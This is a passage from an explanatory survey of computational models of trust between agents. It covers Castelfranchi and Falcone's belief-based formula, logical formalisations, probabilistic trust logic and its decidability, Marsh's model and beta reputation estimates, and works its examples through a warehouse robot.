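degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief in intention × belief in persistence

Each belief gets a number between 0 and 1. Opportunity is the external part, and the other three are internal. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so great skill cannot compensate for a colleague who has no intention of helping. (Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues object to such numbers and formalise the theory in logic.)

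Suppose the robot believes at 11:15 that the bay and the lift will be free (0.9), that its colleague can unload the pallet in time (0.8), that she intends to (0.9) and that she will stick to that intention (0.95). Its degree of trust in her is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.616. Although each belief is fairly strong, the robot expects her to fail nearly four times in ten.

To decide, the robot also needs to know what is at stake. Suppose a pallet she unloads is worth 10, because the robot can fetch the distant stock meanwhile, and a failure is worth −8, because the lorry has to wait. If the robot does the job itself, the outcome is worth a certain 3. Relying on her is worth 0.616 × 10 − 0.384 × 8, or about 3.1, which is slightly more than 3, so the robot should leave her the pallet. The break-even point is a degree of trust of about 0.611.

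Castelfranchi and Falcone give a simple version of the rule, in which the risk the truster accepts in case of failure must be smaller than the expected benefit of success. They say that the full version also takes other possible actions into account. With the same stakes, the simple version would allow the robot to rely on her at any degree of trust above 0.444, even though it would do better to unload the pallets itself when its trust is below 0.611.

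The example also shows that the robot's decision can depend on which factors the designer includes. The formula omits self-confidence, which is on the list of beliefs. Adding it as a fifth factor, even at a high value of 0.95, would lower the degree of trust to about 0.585, and the robot would keep the pallet. That might be a correction, or it might count the same doubt twice, if the figure for intention already allows for the chance that she thinks the job is too hard. The theory gives no general method for telling which.

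It is also unclear exactly what the numbers measure. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the strength of a belief combines the probability of a fact with the truster's trust in the belief itself. Suppose one robot has watched a colleague unload 80 of 100 pallets, and another has watched her unload 4 of 5. Both might estimate the probability that she will unload the next one at 0.8. If each then lowers its estimate to allow for limited evidence, the result is no longer a plain probability, and using it to calculate expected value is harder to justify.

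### A limit on acceptable damage

Now suppose the robot's instructions limit acceptable damage to 5. A failure by its colleague would cause damage of 8, so the robot must not rely on her, even though doing so has the higher expected value. The limit would still rule this out at a degree of trust of 0.99, where relying on her would have an expected value of 9.82, more than three times that of doing the job alone.

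Castelfranchi and Falcone think good artificial decision makers, like people, should sometimes consider one quantity regardless of the others. This has some merit when the robot's probability estimates are poor. If its estimate of 0.99 comes from only a few quiet mornings, a rule that ignores the estimate protects the robot from its own mistake.

A limit of this kind ignores how unlikely a loss is. The example treats doing the job alone as certain to succeed, but a real robot can break down. If there is a slight chance that it will stall and delay the lorry, keeping the pallet also risks a loss of 8, and the limit then forbids both options. A workable version would have to apply only to losses above some minimum probability, or specify what the robot should do when every option exceeds the limit. The earlier case of the hospital's medicine is easier to handle, because the robot's instructions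 rule out *avoidable* risk, so it has to compare the options.

### When the factors are connected

The formula multiplies the four beliefs, and Castelfranchi and Falcone state that this assumes the factors are independent of each other. Under this assumption, for example, if the robot found out how able the colleague is on a given day, it would learn nothing about how willing she is.

They are right that ability and will are separate qualities, in that a person can have one without the other, but the two can still vary together. Suppose the colleague works two different shifts equally often, and the robot does not know which one she is on. If she started at five in the morning, she is tired by 11:15 but has finished her own work. If she started at eleven, she is fresh but has other jobs waiting.

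| Her shift | Able to finish in time | Intends to do it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at five | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Started at eleven | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The averages are the same figures the robot used before. Multiplying them gives 0.72, but she is both able and willing only 70% of the time, because she tends to be most willing when she is least able. With opportunity and persistence unchanged, the true chance of success is about 0.599, not 0.616. Relying on her is then worth about 2.77, which is less than 3, so the robot made the wrong choice even though its beliefs about each factor were accurate.

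Multiplying the factors gives the correct result if the robot estimates how often she intends to do the job *on the occasions when she is able to finish it*. Here that is 0.70 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.95 gives the correct 0.599. In general, the robot has to estimate each factor assuming that the earlier ones hold. This takes more data, since the robot can no longer learn about ability from one set of records and about willingness from another.

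The assumption causes less error when the beliefs are strong. If she is able 80% of the time and willing 90% of the time, she is both between 70% and 80% of the time, so the formula's estimate of 72% is off by at most 8 percentage points. If both figures were 50%, the formula would give 25%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. With all four of the robot's original beliefs, the chance of success could be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on how the factors are connected. Relying on her would then be worth between 1.9 and 6.4, so the narrow win of 3.08 over 3 may not hold.

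Castelfranchi and Falcone describe several such connections. Shortly before assuming independence in their 2000 paper, they note that a truster who believes in the trustee's abilities also believes that the trustee can create opportunities and deal with outside problems. For example, an expert with a broken lift may find a hand truck. In *Transitivity in Trust*, they add that relying on people can change them. Someone who knows that another is counting on her may take pride in the task, pay more attention and try harder, which raises her willingness and even her ability. If being relied on raised the colleague's intention from 0.9 to 0.95 in the original example, leaving her the pallet would be worth about 3.70. The robot therefore has to estimate how she behaves when somebody relies on her, which it cannot learn just by watching her do her own work.

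That later paper replaces the product with any function of opportunity, ability and willingness that preserves their order, so that a stronger belief does not produce weaker trust. The result is the degree of trust, and the truster trusts when it passes a threshold. The paper deliberately leaves aside how the factors interfere with each other. The change removes the doubtful assumption but also most of the formula's content. A designer could now take the smallest factor as the degree of trust, in which case the warehouse robot would have a degree of trust of 0.8 and hand over the pallet without hesitation. As a probability, 0.8 would be correct only if every other cause of failure occurred on days when she was unable to finish anyway.

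### Rational trust, and too much or too little of it

Castelfranchi and Falcone judge the attitude of trust separately from the decision to rely on someone. The attitude is rational if good evidence and sound inference support the beliefs in it. They call the unsupported part of trust "faith". The decision is rational if the attitude is rational and the degree of trust is high enough for the risk. A rational decision can still turn out badly, because a robot with well-founded beliefs and a degree of trust of 0.9 will be let down one time in ten.

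Evidence need not include an understanding of how the trustee works. They accept that repeated experience alone can make trust rational, which partly agrees with those who would have an agent simply count successes and failures.

They recognise two forms of over-confidence. In one, the truster thinks better of the trustee than the evidence warrants. The robot might put its colleague's ability at 0.95 because she has a senior job title, when her record supports only 0.8. In the other, the truster judges the trustee correctly but takes too great a risk. The robot might calculate that relying on her is worth less than doing the job alone, and still leave the pallet to her. Better information would correct the robot's view of her ability, but it would not stop the robot from taking excessive risks.

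Over-confidence leads agents to choose incompetent partners and check too little. It also leads them to delegate too openly, leaving choices to a trustee that can't make them well. The gym booking in Melbourne fits this description, since the user left the choice of method to the agent.

Gathering more evidence about a trustee than a decision requires is another mistake. Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule is that the truster should stop when the next piece of evidence would not be worth the effort of getting it. In the example of the two shifts, the robot can ask its colleague when she started work. If she started at eleven, the robot should leave her the pallet, which is worth about 4.31. If she started at five, leaving it is worth only about 1.23, so the robot should keep the pallet, which is worth 3. The average of 4.31 and 3 is about 3.66, compared with 3 if the robot does not ask. The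 answer is therefore worth about 0.66, which justifies a question that takes ten seconds, but observing her for a week would not be worthwhile because the lorry comes at noon.

Too little trust also causes problems, though Castelfranchi and Falcone infer these from the theory and do not measure them. An agent that distrusts good partners misses chances to work with them. It may wait for more proof, or specify the task in such detail that the trustee cannot use her own skill and local knowledge. It may also check so often that it wastes time and gets in the way. For example, a robot that drives back to the bay every two minutes to count the boxes fetches no stock and blocks the aisle its colleague needs to unload them.

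## Defining and checking trust in logic

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the beliefs behind trust in ordinary language, which leaves a programmer to decide exactly what "she can do it" or "she will do it" means. In *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* (2008), Herzig, Lorini, Castelfranchi and colleagues rewrote the core of the theory in formal logic. A formal definition lets a designer prove what follows from trust and see which assumptions the proof needs. It can also serve as the basis for a program.

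### Trust here and now

The definition has four ingredients: a truster *i*, a trustee *j*, an action α that the trustee might perform, and a goal φ of the truster. In the warehouse, *i* is the robot, *j* is its colleague, α is unloading the pallet and φ is a clear bay. Herzig and colleagues start with "occurrent trust", which is trust that the trustee will act here and now. The truster has it when all four of these formulas are true:

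| Clause | Formula | Meaning in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prefᵢ Eventually φ | The robot prefers futures in which the bay is eventually clear. |
| Capability | Belᵢ ¬Afterⱼ:α ⊥ | The robot believes that its colleague can unload the pallet. |
| Power | Belᵢ Afterⱼ:α φ | The robot believes that the bay will be clear if she unloads the pallet. |
| Intention | Belᵢ Prefⱼ Doesⱼ:α ⊤ | The robot believes that she prefers to unload the pallet now. |

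Belᵢ stands for what the truster believes and Prefᵢ for what it prefers. Afterⱼ:α φ means that φ is true after every possible way *j* could perform α. Doesⱼ:α φ means that *j* is about to perform α and that φ will be true afterwards. ¬ means "not", ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is always false. Doesⱼ:α ⊤ therefore just means that *j* is about to perform α.

The capability formula is the negation of Afterⱼ:α ⊥, which means that a contradiction holds after every possible way for the colleague to unload the pallet. If she cannot unload it, there are no such ways, so any statement holds after all of them, even a contradiction. Afterⱼ:α ⊥ is therefore true exactly when she cannot unload the pallet, and its negation is true exactly when she can. The definition needs a capability clause as well as a power clause because Afterⱼ:α φ would also be true by default if she could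 not unload the pallet.

An agent has capability without power when it can perform the action but the action does not achieve the goal. For example, the colleague might unload every box but stack them all in the middle of the bay. Herzig and colleagues add that power arguably requires knowledge too, since a thief cannot open a safe without knowing the combination, but they leave this requirement out to keep the definition simple.

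Castelfranchi and Falcone's truster infers from its other beliefs that the goal will come about. The logic makes it possible to prove this, with two axioms that Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, set out in 2009. The first axiom connects intention with action (∧ means "and", and → means "if … then"):

(¬Afterⱼ:α ⊥ ∧ Prefⱼ Doesⱼ:α ⊤) → Doesⱼ:α ⊤

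In words, an agent that can perform an action and prefers to perform it now will perform it. The second axiom connects what will happen with what could happen:

Doesⱼ:α φ → ¬Afterⱼ:α ¬φ

If *j* is about to perform α and φ will be true afterwards, then φ cannot be false after every possible way of performing α. The proof has four steps:

1. By the capability and intention clauses, the robot believes that its colleague can unload the pallet and prefers to do so now.
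2. Agents in this logic believe the axioms and everything that follows from their beliefs. By the first axiom, the robot therefore believes that she is about to unload the pallet.
3. Afterwards the bay will be either clear or not clear. If it were not clear, the second axiom would imply that she could unload the pallet without clearing the bay. By the power clause, the robot believes that this is impossible.
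4. The robot therefore believes Doesⱼ:α φ, which means that she is about to unload the pallet and the bay will then be clear.

This proof relies on strong assumptions. The first axiom rules out a colleague who intends to unload the pallet but is about to change her mind. That is reasonable for an action that happens in a single step, and it explains why the definition has no clause for persistence, one of Castelfranchi and Falcone's seven beliefs. But unloading takes fifteen minutes, so a designer would have to treat the whole job as one step, or split it into steps and require trust at each one. Step 2 is also an idealisation, because no real program can work out everything that follows from its beliefs.

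Hübner and colleagues add an axiom that an agent performs an action only if it prefers to, so a forklift that lifts a pallet would have to prefer lifting it. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory allows trust in tools, but in this logic a robot could trust the forklift only by attributing preferences to it.

The formulas define the attitude of trust without comparing the trustee with the alternatives, so the robot may have occurrent trust in its colleague even when it would do better to unload the pallet itself. Another part of the program must decide whether to rely on her.

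### Trust in a standing disposition

On a day with no deliveries, the robot has no goal of clearing the bay, so it has no occurrent trust in its colleague. It may still trust her to unload pallets in general, which Herzig and colleagues call "dispositional trust".

Dispositional trust requires only a potential goal, which is one that the truster does not rule out having some day. The three beliefs about the trustee become conditional. For example, the capability clause becomes

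Belᵢ Henceforth (κ → ¬Afterⱼ:α ⊥)

which means that the truster believes that from now on, whenever condition κ holds, the trustee can perform α. Power and intention have conditions of their own.

Herzig and colleagues use the example of a buyer who trusts a seller to send a product. The seller can send it if he is not sick and has some address for the buyer, even a wrong one. Once sent, the product will reach the buyer if the address is right and the postal service is not on strike. The seller will intend to send it if, for instance, he believes that the buyer has ordered and paid.

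They find the condition for intention the hardest to specify, because a trustee may act for a reward, out of obedience to a rule or out of kindness. They give formulas for two cases. A *willing* trustee intends to act whenever it believes the truster wants it to. An *obedient* trustee intends to act whenever it believes it has an obligation to. The robot therefore needs to tell a willing colleague that it wants the pallet unloaded, but show an obedient one that the rota assigns her the job.

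Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust leads to occurrent trust when the truster acquires the goal and believes that all three conditions hold. A robot can therefore store general beliefs about its colleague and apply them to each new pallet.

Herzig and colleagues point out that the definition does not guarantee that the three conditions can hold together. Suppose the colleague can finish in time only when she is fresh, but is willing only after finishing her own work, when she is always tired. The robot would have dispositional trust in her, but could never have a good reason to rely on her. Herzig and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, in which the truster must not rule out a time when it has the goal and all three conditions hold.

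In their account, reputation has the same structure, but with a group's goals and beliefs in place of an individual's. A group belief is what the members publicly accept, which may differ from what each privately thinks. A new robot may believe that its colleague has a good reputation in the warehouse without believing that she deserves it.

### A program that applies the definition

Hübner and colleagues implemented occurrent trust in Jason, a language for programming belief-desire-intention agents. They tried it in the ART testbed, a simulated market in art appraisals that trust researchers use to compare agents. Clients bring each agent paintings from various eras. An agent appraises some eras better than others and has more paintings than it can appraise alone, so it has to ask other agents for opinions, and they may lie. Accurate appraisers attract more clients and so earn more money.

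Under the program's main rule, the agent trusts a partner to appraise a painting if it has the goal of getting a good appraisal, believes the partner will answer, and believes the answer will be good.

- The strength of the belief that the partner will answer is the share of past requests that the partner has answered. It has to exceed 0.9.
- The strength of the belief that the answer will be good is the partner's "image" for that era, which has to exceed 0.5. The image starts at 0.5. After each round in which the partner gives opinions, it moves halfway towards 1 minus the average relative error of those opinions. The agent also stops trusting any partner whose appraisal is wrong by more than ten times the painting's value, which it treats as a sign of insincerity.

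The strength of trust is the smaller of the two values. Suppose a partner has answered 19 of 20 requests, which gives 0.95, and has an image of 0.5. It then values a $1,000 painting at $800. The relative error is 0.2, so the image moves from 0.5 to 0.65, halfway to 0.8. The agent therefore trusts this partner with strength 0.65. If the partner had answered only 17 of 20 requests, which gives 0.85, the agent would not trust it at all, however good its appraisals were.

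Under these rules, the agent cannot trust a stranger, because the stranger has no record of answered requests and its image of exactly 0.5 is not enough. When the agent has too few trusted partners, it chooses others at random from those it considers sincere. This gives it the evidence it needs to start trusting some of them.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2000 formula multiplies the strengths of the beliefs, whereas this program takes the smallest. That choice comes from a logic of graded belief in which an agent that believes one statement with strength at least *x* and another with strength at least *y* believes both together with strength at least the smaller of *x* and *y*. An agent can use these strengths to rank partners, but they are not probabilities, and the smallest of them can overstate the chance of success.

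Hübner and colleagues ran their agent against the four best agents from the 2008 ART contest, one that always cheated and one that was always honest. Averaged over ten runs, their agent was in the group that came second. They note that its earnings depended heavily on the thresholds and on how it updated its beliefs, neither of which they had optimised. The result shows that a program built on the definition can compete, but not how much of the score came from the definition.

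The program also loses the distinction between capability and intention, which the theory was meant to preserve. The axioms make "can and intends to" equivalent to "will", so Hübner and colleagues merged capability and intention into one belief that the partner will answer. The agent then cannot tell a partner that is too busy to answer from one that does not want to. This is harmless if the agent only has to choose another partner, but a warehouse robot might need to know the difference, because it could help a busy colleague by taking over some of her work.

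### Trust in information, and trust without beliefs

A robot has to decide which reports to believe as well as whom to rely on for work. If another robot reports that the lift is working again, for example, it has to decide whether to plan a route that uses the lift. *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (Churn-Jung Liau, 2003) presents a logic for this kind of trust, in which an agent trusts a source about a particular statement. If the agent believes that the source has told it the statement, and trusts the source about it, then it believes the statement. Trust therefore leads to new beliefs in Liau's logic, whereas for Herzig and colleagues trust consists of beliefs that the agent already has. Liau's logic also doesn't require the truster to have a goal, so the robot can trust the report about the lift even if it doesn't plan to use the lift.

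Liau's logic does not describe how trust in a source changes. *A Tool for Reasoning about Trust and Belief* (Hunter and Iglesias, 2024) presents software in which trust in a source rises after accurate reports and falls after inaccurate ones.

Two newer logics also deal with trust in information. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) labels each belief with the data it comes from and the data the agent trusts. A belief that requires no trust is always true. The agent also takes any belief based on data it trusts to be true, but such a belief may be false. The logic also covers announcements of new data, so a designer can work out what an agent will believe after each one.

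*Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) starts from the principles that trust has to be earned and that trust begets trust. It uses intuitionistic logic, in which a statement counts as true only if there is a proof of it. Trusting a statement is weaker than verifying it, so a trusted statement need not be true. An agent that trusts two statements separately also trusts them together. That rule would fail for a robot that trusts any report with a probability above 0.8, because two independent reports, each with a probability of 0.85, are both true with a probability of only about 0.72. Like Liau's logic, these newer systems can help the robot decide what to believe about the lift, but they have no clauses about whether a colleague can and will unload a pallet.

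*Trust as Dependence* (Singh, 2011) removes beliefs from the definition of trust. It treats trust as a connector between two parts of a system, with a condition and an expected result. For example, a customer trusts a merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays. This trust ends once the goods arrive, because the customer has nothing more to expect. If the customer must pay and give an address, the trust depends only on the address once the customer has paid. If the customer has met every condition and the merchant still fails to deliver, the merchant has betrayed the customer's trust.

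An agent may use beliefs to implement such a connector, but it doesn't have to. On Singh's view, trust therefore exists even between the warehouse robot with a fixed rule for heavy pallets and the person who receives them, since the designers built it into the software. His account helps engineers list what each part of a system relies on the others to do. But Singh deliberately separates representing trust from judging who deserves it, so a robot cannot use his rules alone to choose between two colleagues.

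### Adding probability and changing minds

Huang and colleagues wanted a logic of cognitive trust that produces probabilities and that a computer can check automatically. They found that earlier formal versions of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory had neither feature. Their logic, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), describes trust between agents whose goals and intentions can change.

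The underlying model is a stochastic game. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each possible next state. For example, if the colleague starts unloading while the robot leaves to fetch stock, in the next state the work may be under way or the lift may have broken.

Each agent in the game also has a set of goals and one intention. Goals in this model are general attitudes, such as selflessness or a taste for risk, and they may conflict. An intention determines how the agent chooses its actions. The game therefore changes both when agents act and when their goals or intentions change.

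An intention is *legal* if the agent could adopt it in the current state, and *possible* if the agent might actually adopt it, given what has happened so far. A colleague at the bay could decide to unload the pallet or ignore it, so both intentions are legal. If she always helps when the robot is in a hurry, only the intention to unload is possible.

Agents cannot see each other's goals and intentions, so each has *preference functions*, which give the probabilities it assigns to changes in another agent's goals or intentions. Despite the name, these functions do not describe what the agent itself wants. The probabilities may come from experience or social norms. An agent with no information can treat all the options as equally likely.

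An agent's *beliefs* combine these probabilities with what it has observed. Several histories may fit the same observations. The agent assigns each of these histories a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule when it observes something new. PRTL* then uses the following operators for a truster A, a trustee B and a task:

| Operator | When the truster compares it with a minimum level |
|---|---|
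| Belief | How probable A considers it that someone will complete the task |
| Competence trust (CT) | The chance of success if B adopts the *best* of its *legal* intentions, averaged over the histories that A considers possible |
| Disposition trust (DT) | The chance of success if B adopts the *worst* of its *possible* intentions, averaged in the same way |

Two other operators express dependence. A depends strongly on B when B can determine, by its choice of intention, whether the chance of success reaches the required level. A depends weakly on B when the intentions A expects B to have offer a better chance of success than the best intention A could adopt itself.

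In a shorter 2017 version of the work, Huang and colleagues' definition of strong dependence required B to be willing to help. In the 2019 definition it is enough that B could help, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "dependence". If the robot's battery is flat and only one person can recharge it, the robot depends on that person even if she refuses.

### The trust game

Huang and colleagues illustrate the logic with a game between Alice, who has $10, and Bob, who has $5. Alice can withhold her money or invest it with Bob, who then turns their combined $15 into $40. Bob can share the $40 equally or keep it all. The table shows how much each ends up with, with Alice's amount first.

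| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

If both care only about money, Bob will keep the $40. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps her $10, even though both would gain if she invested and he shared. In experiments, most people in Alice's position invest.

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers explained this by adding trust to the payoffs. If sharing adds 5 to Bob's payoff because he gains Alice's trust, and keeping the money subtracts 20 because he loses her trust, then sharing is worth 25 to him and keeping is worth 20. Alice can then expect him to share. Huang and colleagues instead explain it through the agents' goals and beliefs.

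Alice is either "active" and invests with probability 0.9, or "passive" and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an "investor" who wants a long-term relationship or an "opportunist" who wants quick profit. An opportunist always keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active.

Before Alice moves, Bob believes there is a 2/3 probability that she is active. Suppose she then invests. The probability that she is active and invests is 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6, and the probability that she is passive and invests is 1/3 × 0.3, or 0.1. Bob's belief that she is active therefore rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. Since this is above the threshold of 0.7, he will share if he is an investor.

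Alice wants to know how far she can trust Bob to share. In PRTL*, she would evaluate the formula

DT≥? (Alice, Bob) ○ (Bob's action = share)

where ○ means "in the next step" and the question mark asks for the highest level at which the formula is true. Alice considers an investor and an opportunist equally likely. An investor's only possible intention is to share, and an opportunist's is to keep, so the value is

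1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Alice's competence trust is 1, because sharing is a legal intention for both kinds of Bob (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1). She can be certain that Bob is able to share, but her trust in his willingness is only 1/2. The logic thus distinguishes ability from willingness, as Castelfranchi and Falcone intended.

Alice's *belief* that Bob will share has yet another value. She does not know that an investor will certainly share in this situation, and her preference function assigns sharing a probability of 3/4. Her belief is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8.

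Disposition trust is higher than belief here because its definition uses Bob's real possible intentions, which Alice cannot see. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. They describe an alternative that uses Alice's preference function and would give a value of 3/8, but they keep the original definition because it is simpler when one agent reasons about another's trust.

The choice of definition could change what Alice does. If she cares only about her own money, the expected value of investing is 20 times the probability that Bob will share, while withholding guarantees her 10. At a probability of 1/2, the two options are equally good. At 3/8, investing is worth only 7.5, so she should withhold. The alternative definition better fits the cognitive view, which treats trust as consisting of the truster's own beliefs. The original is more useful to an observer who knows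 how Bob decides and wants to judge how far Alice's uncertainty about his goals limits her trust.

Disposition trust can also be too low, because it depends only on the worst possible intention, however unlikely that intention is. Suppose an investor shares 99 times in 100 and otherwise keeps the money. Keeping the money is now a possible intention, so the worst case for an investor is 0, and Alice's disposition trust falls from 1/2 to 0. Huang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give each agent only one or a few possible intentions in each situation.

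In PRTL*, behaviour can also depend on trust. For example, in the 2017 version, Alice invests only if her disposition trust in Bob is at least 0.7. Bob can take her trust into account because the logic can express his belief about how much she trusts him. The logic can also express overtrust. If a rating agency has given Bob a trust value of 0.4 and Alice's trust in him is 0.5, a program can report that she overtrusts him, though that conclusion is only as reliable as the agency's rating.

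### What a computer can check

The trust game is small enough to work through by hand. For larger systems, Huang and colleagues want to use model checking, in which a program determines whether a formula is true in a finite model. A designer might use it to check whether a robot's trust in its human colleague will recover to 0.8 after one failure, or whether the colleague will ever overtrust the robot.

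Huang and colleagues prove that no program can answer every such question correctly, which means that model checking for PRTL* is undecidable. This is true even if the formula concerns only one agent's beliefs.

The difficulty arises because beliefs depend on the whole history of observations. A warehouse model may have only a few states, but the robot's belief assigns a probability to each one, and there are infinitely many possible assignments. The robot's trust might be 0.61 after one delivery, 0.64 after the next and 0.62 after a third, and keep changing indefinitely. A program that searches for a history in which trust reaches 0.8 may run forever without finding one or establishing that none exists.

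The proof uses a known undecidable problem about probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton is a machine that reads a sequence of symbols and changes state at random after each one. No program can determine for every such machine whether some sequence gives it at least a certain probability of finishing in an accepting state. Huang and colleagues turn any such machine into a multiagent system, so that the question about the machine becomes a question about an agent's beliefs. A program that could check every PRTL* formula could therefore also solve the automaton problem, so no such program can exist.

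Bob's rule for sharing is an example of what Huang and colleagues call a guard, a rule that ties intentions to beliefs. Working out from the guards which intentions agents will adopt is also undecidable in general.

Checking becomes possible if the designer restricts the formulas and models. Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions:

| Version | What a designer can check | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
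|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Beliefs and trust over a limited number of steps | No "always" or "until", and limited nesting of beliefs about beliefs | At most exponential time, and PSPACE-hard |
| PRTL*₁ | Some long-run properties of beliefs and trust | One agent's beliefs and trust, no nesting, no guards, and stable beliefs | PSPACE-complete |
| PQRTL*₁ | Whether an agent eventually becomes certain of a fact, or fully trusts another to bring it about | Only beliefs and trust with a value of 1, no guards, and facts that stay true once they become true | Polynomial time |

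When checking takes polynomial time, a computer can usually handle fairly large models. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. BPRTL* illustrates why the amount of computation can rise so quickly. If each step has two possible outcomes, ten steps produce 1,024 histories and thirty produce more than a billion.

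BPRTL* suits the warehouse best. The noon deadline limits how many steps the robot has to consider, and guards allow its colleague's intentions to depend on what she believes. Huang and colleagues considered BPRTL* more practical than the other two versions and chose it as the basis for a tool they had not yet built in 2019.

PRTL*₁ excludes much of what makes trust useful to a robot. Its stability condition allows the answer to a question about trust to depend on which states the agent considers possible, but not on small shifts in their probabilities. A robot whose confidence in a colleague slowly rises past a threshold of 0.8 breaks this condition. PQRTL*₁ is fast to check, but it covers only complete trust. A robot whose degree of trust in its colleague is 0.616 cannot use it to decide whether that degree is high enough.

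Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could also forget old observations. People tend to remember recent experience better. Checking becomes decidable if an agent discards sufficiently old memories, but a robot that does this might forget a rare, serious failure.

*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* explores a less formal approach, in which a language model reasons in ordinary language about the beliefs that make up trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. It also examines whether the model can play one party in a relationship and plan how to build trust. A language model does not need a complete description of everyone's possible intentions, but its answer lacks the guarantee that a model checker provides.

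That guarantee applies only to the model the designer supplies. In the trust game, if Alice's estimate of the probability that an investor will share changes from 3/4 to 1, her belief rises from 3/8 to 1/2, and investing becomes as good as withholding. A warehouse robot would need similar estimates of how its colleague's intentions change, and a model checker cannot verify those estimates.

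## Trust as a probability learned from experience

On a rival view, the robot's trust in its colleague is its estimate of the probability that she will unload the next pallet. The robot can check at noon whether the pallet is empty, and estimate this probability from how often it has been empty before. It does not need to estimate her intentions, which it cannot see.

The case for this view is largely practical. A robot can update a probability after every pallet and combine it with figures from other robots. It can also check its estimates against the results. If it put her chances of unloading at 0.75 before each of a hundred pallets and she unloaded about 75, the estimates were sound. A belief about her willingness is harder to check, because a pallet left full could mean that she was unwilling or that her lift was broken.

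The definition behind this work comes from Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*. Trust is "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform a particular action. The truster forms this expectation before it can monitor the action, or whether or not it ever could, and the action has to affect what the truster itself does. Gambetta keeps the probability apart from the threshold above which a person acts on it. The threshold depends on the person's appetite for risk and on what a mistake would cost. A soldier who walks about in a trench in sight of the enemy, for instance, needs extremely high trust that the other side will keep an unspoken truce. (The economist Oliver Williamson later argued that calculation of this kind needs no concept of trust at all.)

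### Marsh's model

Stephen Marsh built the first full computational model of trust in 1994, and restates it in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of a later textbook. He distinguishes three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition to trust, general trust is its trust in a particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular task. Each has a value from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1. Marsh excludes +1 because he regards complete trust as blind acceptance, without weighing evidence.

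An agent in this model compares two quantities:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Utility is what the truster stands to gain, and importance is how much it wants the task done. If situational trust is above the threshold, the truster cooperates.

Suppose the robot's earlier dealings with its colleague left trust values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A "realist" robot takes the average, 0.7. If the utility of an unloaded pallet is 0.8 and its importance is 0.9, situational trust is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50. With a perceived risk of 0.4 and a perceived competence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.45, so the robot leaves the pallet to her. A "pessimist" robot uses the lowest past value, 0.4, which gives a situational trust of about 0.29. This is below the threshold, so it keeps the pallet.

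The formulas have some odd consequences. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out of the decision. It does affect how much trust rises or falls after a good or bad outcome. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, an agent could also have positive situational trust in somebody it distrusts, for a job that would harm it. Marsh noticed this and later assumed that utility is never negative. His 1994 threshold formula also divides by the sum of competence and general trust, which is zero when distrust exactly offsets competence. The textbook leaves general trust out of that formula.

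More basically, situational trust is not a probability in Gambetta's sense. If the utility of an unloaded pallet halves, the robot's situational trust in its colleague halves too, although she is just as likely to unload it as before. Later researchers complained that many trust models rested on handcrafted formulas, and wanted a firmer statistical basis. Marsh defends his model by arguing that people should be able to understand a model that helps them decide whom to trust, and that they can replace any part of his with something that suits them better.

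### Counting good and bad outcomes

The beta estimate is the standard way to get a probability from a record of successes and failures. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used it to build a rating system for online trade, and researchers have since applied it to language-model agents that negotiate.

Suppose the colleague unloads each pallet on time with a fixed probability *p*, which the robot does not know. Before it has seen her work, it treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then sees *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones. By Bayes' rule, it should now weight each value of *p* in proportion to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, which is how probable that record would be if the value were correct. These weights form a beta distribution. The robot's estimate is the weighted average of *p*:

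estimate = ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers *a* and *b*, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over that range is a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!. Substituting this and cancelling gives

estimate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

Eight good outcomes and two bad ones therefore give 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. This is lower than the plain success rate of 0.8 because the formula works as if the robot had seen one more success and one more failure.

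These two imaginary outcomes matter less as the record grows. A robot that has watched a colleague unload 80 of 100 pallets estimates her chance of success at 0.79, while one that has watched her unload 4 of 5 estimates it at 0.71. Both estimates take the amount of evidence into account, and because they are still probabilities, the robots can use them to calculate expected value.

The distribution also gives a measure of confidence. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, define it as the probability that the true value of *p* lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 99% after 100 pallets and 43% after five. A robot with the shorter record has good reason to ask others about her before relying on her.

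### Forgetting

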